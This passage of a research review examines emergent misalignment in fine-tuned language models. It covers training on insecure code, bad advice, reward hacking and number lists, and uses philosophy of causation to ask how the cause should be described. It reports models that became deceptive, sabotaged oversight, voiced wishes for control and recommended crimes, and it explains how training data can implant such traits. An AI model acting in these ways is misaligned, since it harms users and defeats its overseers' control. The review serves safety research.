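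In those experiments the model copied whole responses written by another model that had been told to be wrong, so it might have picked up malice from details of the text. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own responses and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers also caused misalignment. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so emergent misalignment is not just the loss of learned refusals.

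*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by cheating, such as writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. Tan and colleagues produced broad misalignment by training on a dataset of mostly low-stakes hacks. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Training on reward hacking is evidently a treatment with several versions, and whether it produces broad misalignment depends on the version and on the test.

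Some of the other causes contain nothing harmful to copy:

- Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models became misaligned to some degree, while models trained on popular tastes did not.
- *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that number sequences can be enough. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any list containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining lists could still cause misalignment.

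Insecure code is therefore sufficient for broad misalignment in Betley and colleagues' set-up, but not necessary for it in general. In Mackie's terms it is an INUS condition, because it has this effect only when the user's request gives no reason for the code to be insecure, and because bad medical advice or number lists can produce misalignment too. Insecure code must also make up a large share of the data. In datasets of fixed size, Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 75% of the code responses were insecure, while 25% was enough for subtly wrong health advice.

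### How specifically should we describe the cause?

Three possible descriptions of the cause fit Betley and colleagues' insecure arm: insecure code, harmful responses to people who had not asked for them, and evidence that the assistant has a bad character.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo discussed this kind of choice in *Mental Causation* (1992). Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck only at red things, and it pecks at a scarlet triangle. "It pecked because the triangle was scarlet" is too specific, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one. "It pecked because the triangle was coloured" is too general, since it would have ignored a blue one. Yablo called a cause *proportional* to its effect if the description includes what the effect required and nothing more. James Woodward applies a related idea to variables. In his version, a good description of a cause distinguishes the conditions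 that make a difference to the effect and ignores other differences.

Retraining can show that a description is too general, because it covers training data that doesn't produce the property, or too specific, because other data also produces it.

| Description of the cause | Applies, but no broad misalignment on the usual test | Does not apply, but some broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Insecure code requested for teaching | Bad health, legal or car advice |
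| Harmful responses to ordinary requests | Datasets in which only 5% of responses are harmful | Unpopular tastes; number lists |
| Evidence of a bad character that the prompt does not account for | Cheating on real coding tasks | Popular chemistry answers |

The third description is the best because it explains why the teaching arm differs from the insecure arm, and why the sentence about a malicious assistant greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. It is still not quite proportional. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Fine-tuning on almost anything may weaken a model's earlier safety training a little. If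 so, the difference in misalignment between models trained on downvoted and upvoted answers is a better estimate of the effect of bad answers than the total misalignment after training on downvoted ones.

The third description is also circular. An out-of-tune recorder solo isn't obviously evidence of bad character, and the main reason to treat it as evidence is that the models became misaligned. To avoid this, researchers could ask people to rate the character each dataset suggests before fine-tuning, then check whether the ratings predict the results.

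A still more general description, without the word "bad", is that training examples can shift a model towards whatever kind of person would have written them. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found evidence for this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, where they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 factually defensible answers about economics. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on topics such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaws are relaxing, barely changed.

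But ideology does not account for all the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning data raised the model's score for extreme right-wing content from 0.09 to 0.28, and its score for extreme left-wing content from 0.11 to 0.31. Adopting a right-wing character should not increase extreme left-wing content. Many of the test questions pressed the model for extreme answers, so fine-tuning may also have made it more likely to comply.

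Proportionality depends on which effect and which alternatives are being considered. A company choosing between two sets of code for fine-tuning can reasonably say that one would cause misalignment because it is insecure, since neither set contains medical advice. If the company screened all its data only for insecure code, it would let the medical advice through.

### Whether format is part of the cause

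Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, kept the content of training examples but changed their format. One original example gives a user false advice about exercise and donating blood. The rewritten version asks for a small program, and the same false advice appears in the code. Such changes lowered the rate of misaligned answers in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

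Format therefore makes a difference even when the harmful claim stays the same, and none of the three descriptions includes it. But the rewriting may be a bundled intervention, because the new format may also weaken the evidence of bad character. A false rule inside a function is not addressed to anyone it might hurt. Having people rate both versions would help here too.

### Do the misaligned models share a mechanism?

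If many kinds of data produce misalignment by making the same change inside the model, that would be a reason to describe them as one cause. Wang and colleagues looked for such a change with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into many features, each active only occasionally. Of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked out the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, is usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

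Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. How much the feature increased after fine-tuning also distinguished the misaligned models from the others without error. The feature is therefore a plausible mediator between bad training data and bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that amplifying a bad one is an easy way to make bad advice more likely.

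The models nevertheless differed in how they were misaligned, which the single misalignment score does not show. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned wanting control or violating privacy, and those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

Li and colleagues argue that the shared mechanism has limits. In each fine-tuned model they computed a *misalignment direction*, a pattern of internal activity that goes with misaligned answers. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that these directions were nearly the same after different fine-tunes. Li and colleagues compared the directions from their own models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

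| Starting model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

They then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Ablating its own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.3%, so that direction does not play the same role in both models. This is good evidence against one universal direction, but weaker evidence against a shared feature like the toxic persona. A direction computed from whole answers can also reflect their subject or style, and the answers of code-trained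 models may differ in both.

Fine-tuning may cause misalignment partly by suppressing good features, as well as by adding bad ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers penalized changes to selected features during fine-tuning. This prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but misalignment came back with further training despite the penalty. As with the grid patterns, the same property can apparently arise through more than one mechanism.

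### The starting model, the schedule and the data

Fine-tuning changes a model that has already learned a great deal, so the starting model is part of Mackie's $X$. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) has a design that can separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data. The researchers fine-tuned three starting models on 12 pairs of datasets covering three domains and four tasks. The two datasets in a pair differ only in whether the responses are aligned or misaligned.

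Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several training schedules, which set how the size of the weight changes rises and falls during training. They hoped that some schedules would teach the advice without the broad misalignment, but none clearly did. Misalignment usually increased as the loss on the training data fell. At least for the schedules and dataset they tried, the schedule seems to matter mainly by changing how well the model learns the bad examples.

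The starting model had more influence. Zhang and colleagues recorded its internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning and used it to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how misaligned the answers were afterwards. But the data also contributed, because different datasets produced different patterns of misalignment in the same starting model.

Li and colleagues found a simpler predictor. They measured the distance between the starting model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts and its average activity on the training prompts. The smaller the distance, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest near the training data.

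That account usefully describes where misalignment appears, but it does not explain why insecure code causes it and secure code does not. The two datasets contain similar requests, so a given test prompt should be about equally far from both, and the difference must come from the responses.

Li and colleagues also use distance to argue against the persona explanation. When they told a model to be evil, they found no consistent relation between distance and evilness, so they reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. The average correlation for the evil instruction was only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models. In the Olmo model, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 with fine-tuning. A persona that becomes stronger in contexts resembling the training data would also fit their results. They have a good case against a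 complete switch of character, but Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't require one.

### From "can be induced by" to "was caused by"

In these experiments, researchers know why the model became misaligned. Wang and colleagues' models became misaligned after training on wrong advice but not after training on correct advice. The probability of necessity in that set-up is therefore close to 1, meaning that a misaligned model would almost certainly have been well behaved if it had been trained on the correct advice instead.

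Suppose a company finds that its released chatbot recommends crimes to users, and that its training data included some insecure code. Betley and colleagues' result gives only a how-possibly explanation, showing that the code could have caused the behavior. To conclude that it did, the company has to rule out other sources, such as bad advice elsewhere in the data or rewards for cheating. If it finds several of these, the behavior may be overdetermined, meaning that more than one source was sufficient to cause it. In that case, removing the code alone would not stop it.

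The amount of insecure code and its place in training also matter. In the experiments, a short final round of training usually consisted entirely of bad examples. Minder and colleagues object that such narrow training is an unrealistic proxy for how companies train models. Graham and colleagues cite this objection, but the ideological shifts they produced in models survived when they mixed in ordinary data. Later training can also undo the effect. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Insecure code early in the chatbot's training might therefore have had no lasting effect.

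The chatbot's misaligned behaviour could be a clue to which data caused it, because different datasets produce different patterns of misalignment. If the chatbot often talked about gaining control, that would fit insecure code somewhat better than bad health advice. The clue is weak, since Wang and colleagues compared only a limited number of datasets, and the patterns may depend on the starting model.

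Tracing methods can also suggest which examples to test by retraining. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) calculated how each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure training examples would change a model's weights, and compared this with the changes that the model's own harmful answers would produce. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one matched the harmful answers better 86.5% of the time in one misaligned model but only 60.4% of the time in another, where guessing would give 50%. Like influence scores, these comparisons cannot replace a retraining experiment.

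The company can test this directly by going back to the model from before the suspect data, replacing the insecure responses with secure responses to the same requests, and repeating the rest of the training with several seeds. If the new models are well behaved and repeats with the original data are not, the insecure code was a cause of the misalignment. Outsiders usually lack the data and the earlier weights, so they may instead fine-tune the released chatbot, or a similar model, on insecure code and observe its behaviour getting worse. That experiment can show that the model is susceptible to insecure code, but it would give the same result if the chatbot's original misbehaviour had come entirely from bad medical advice.
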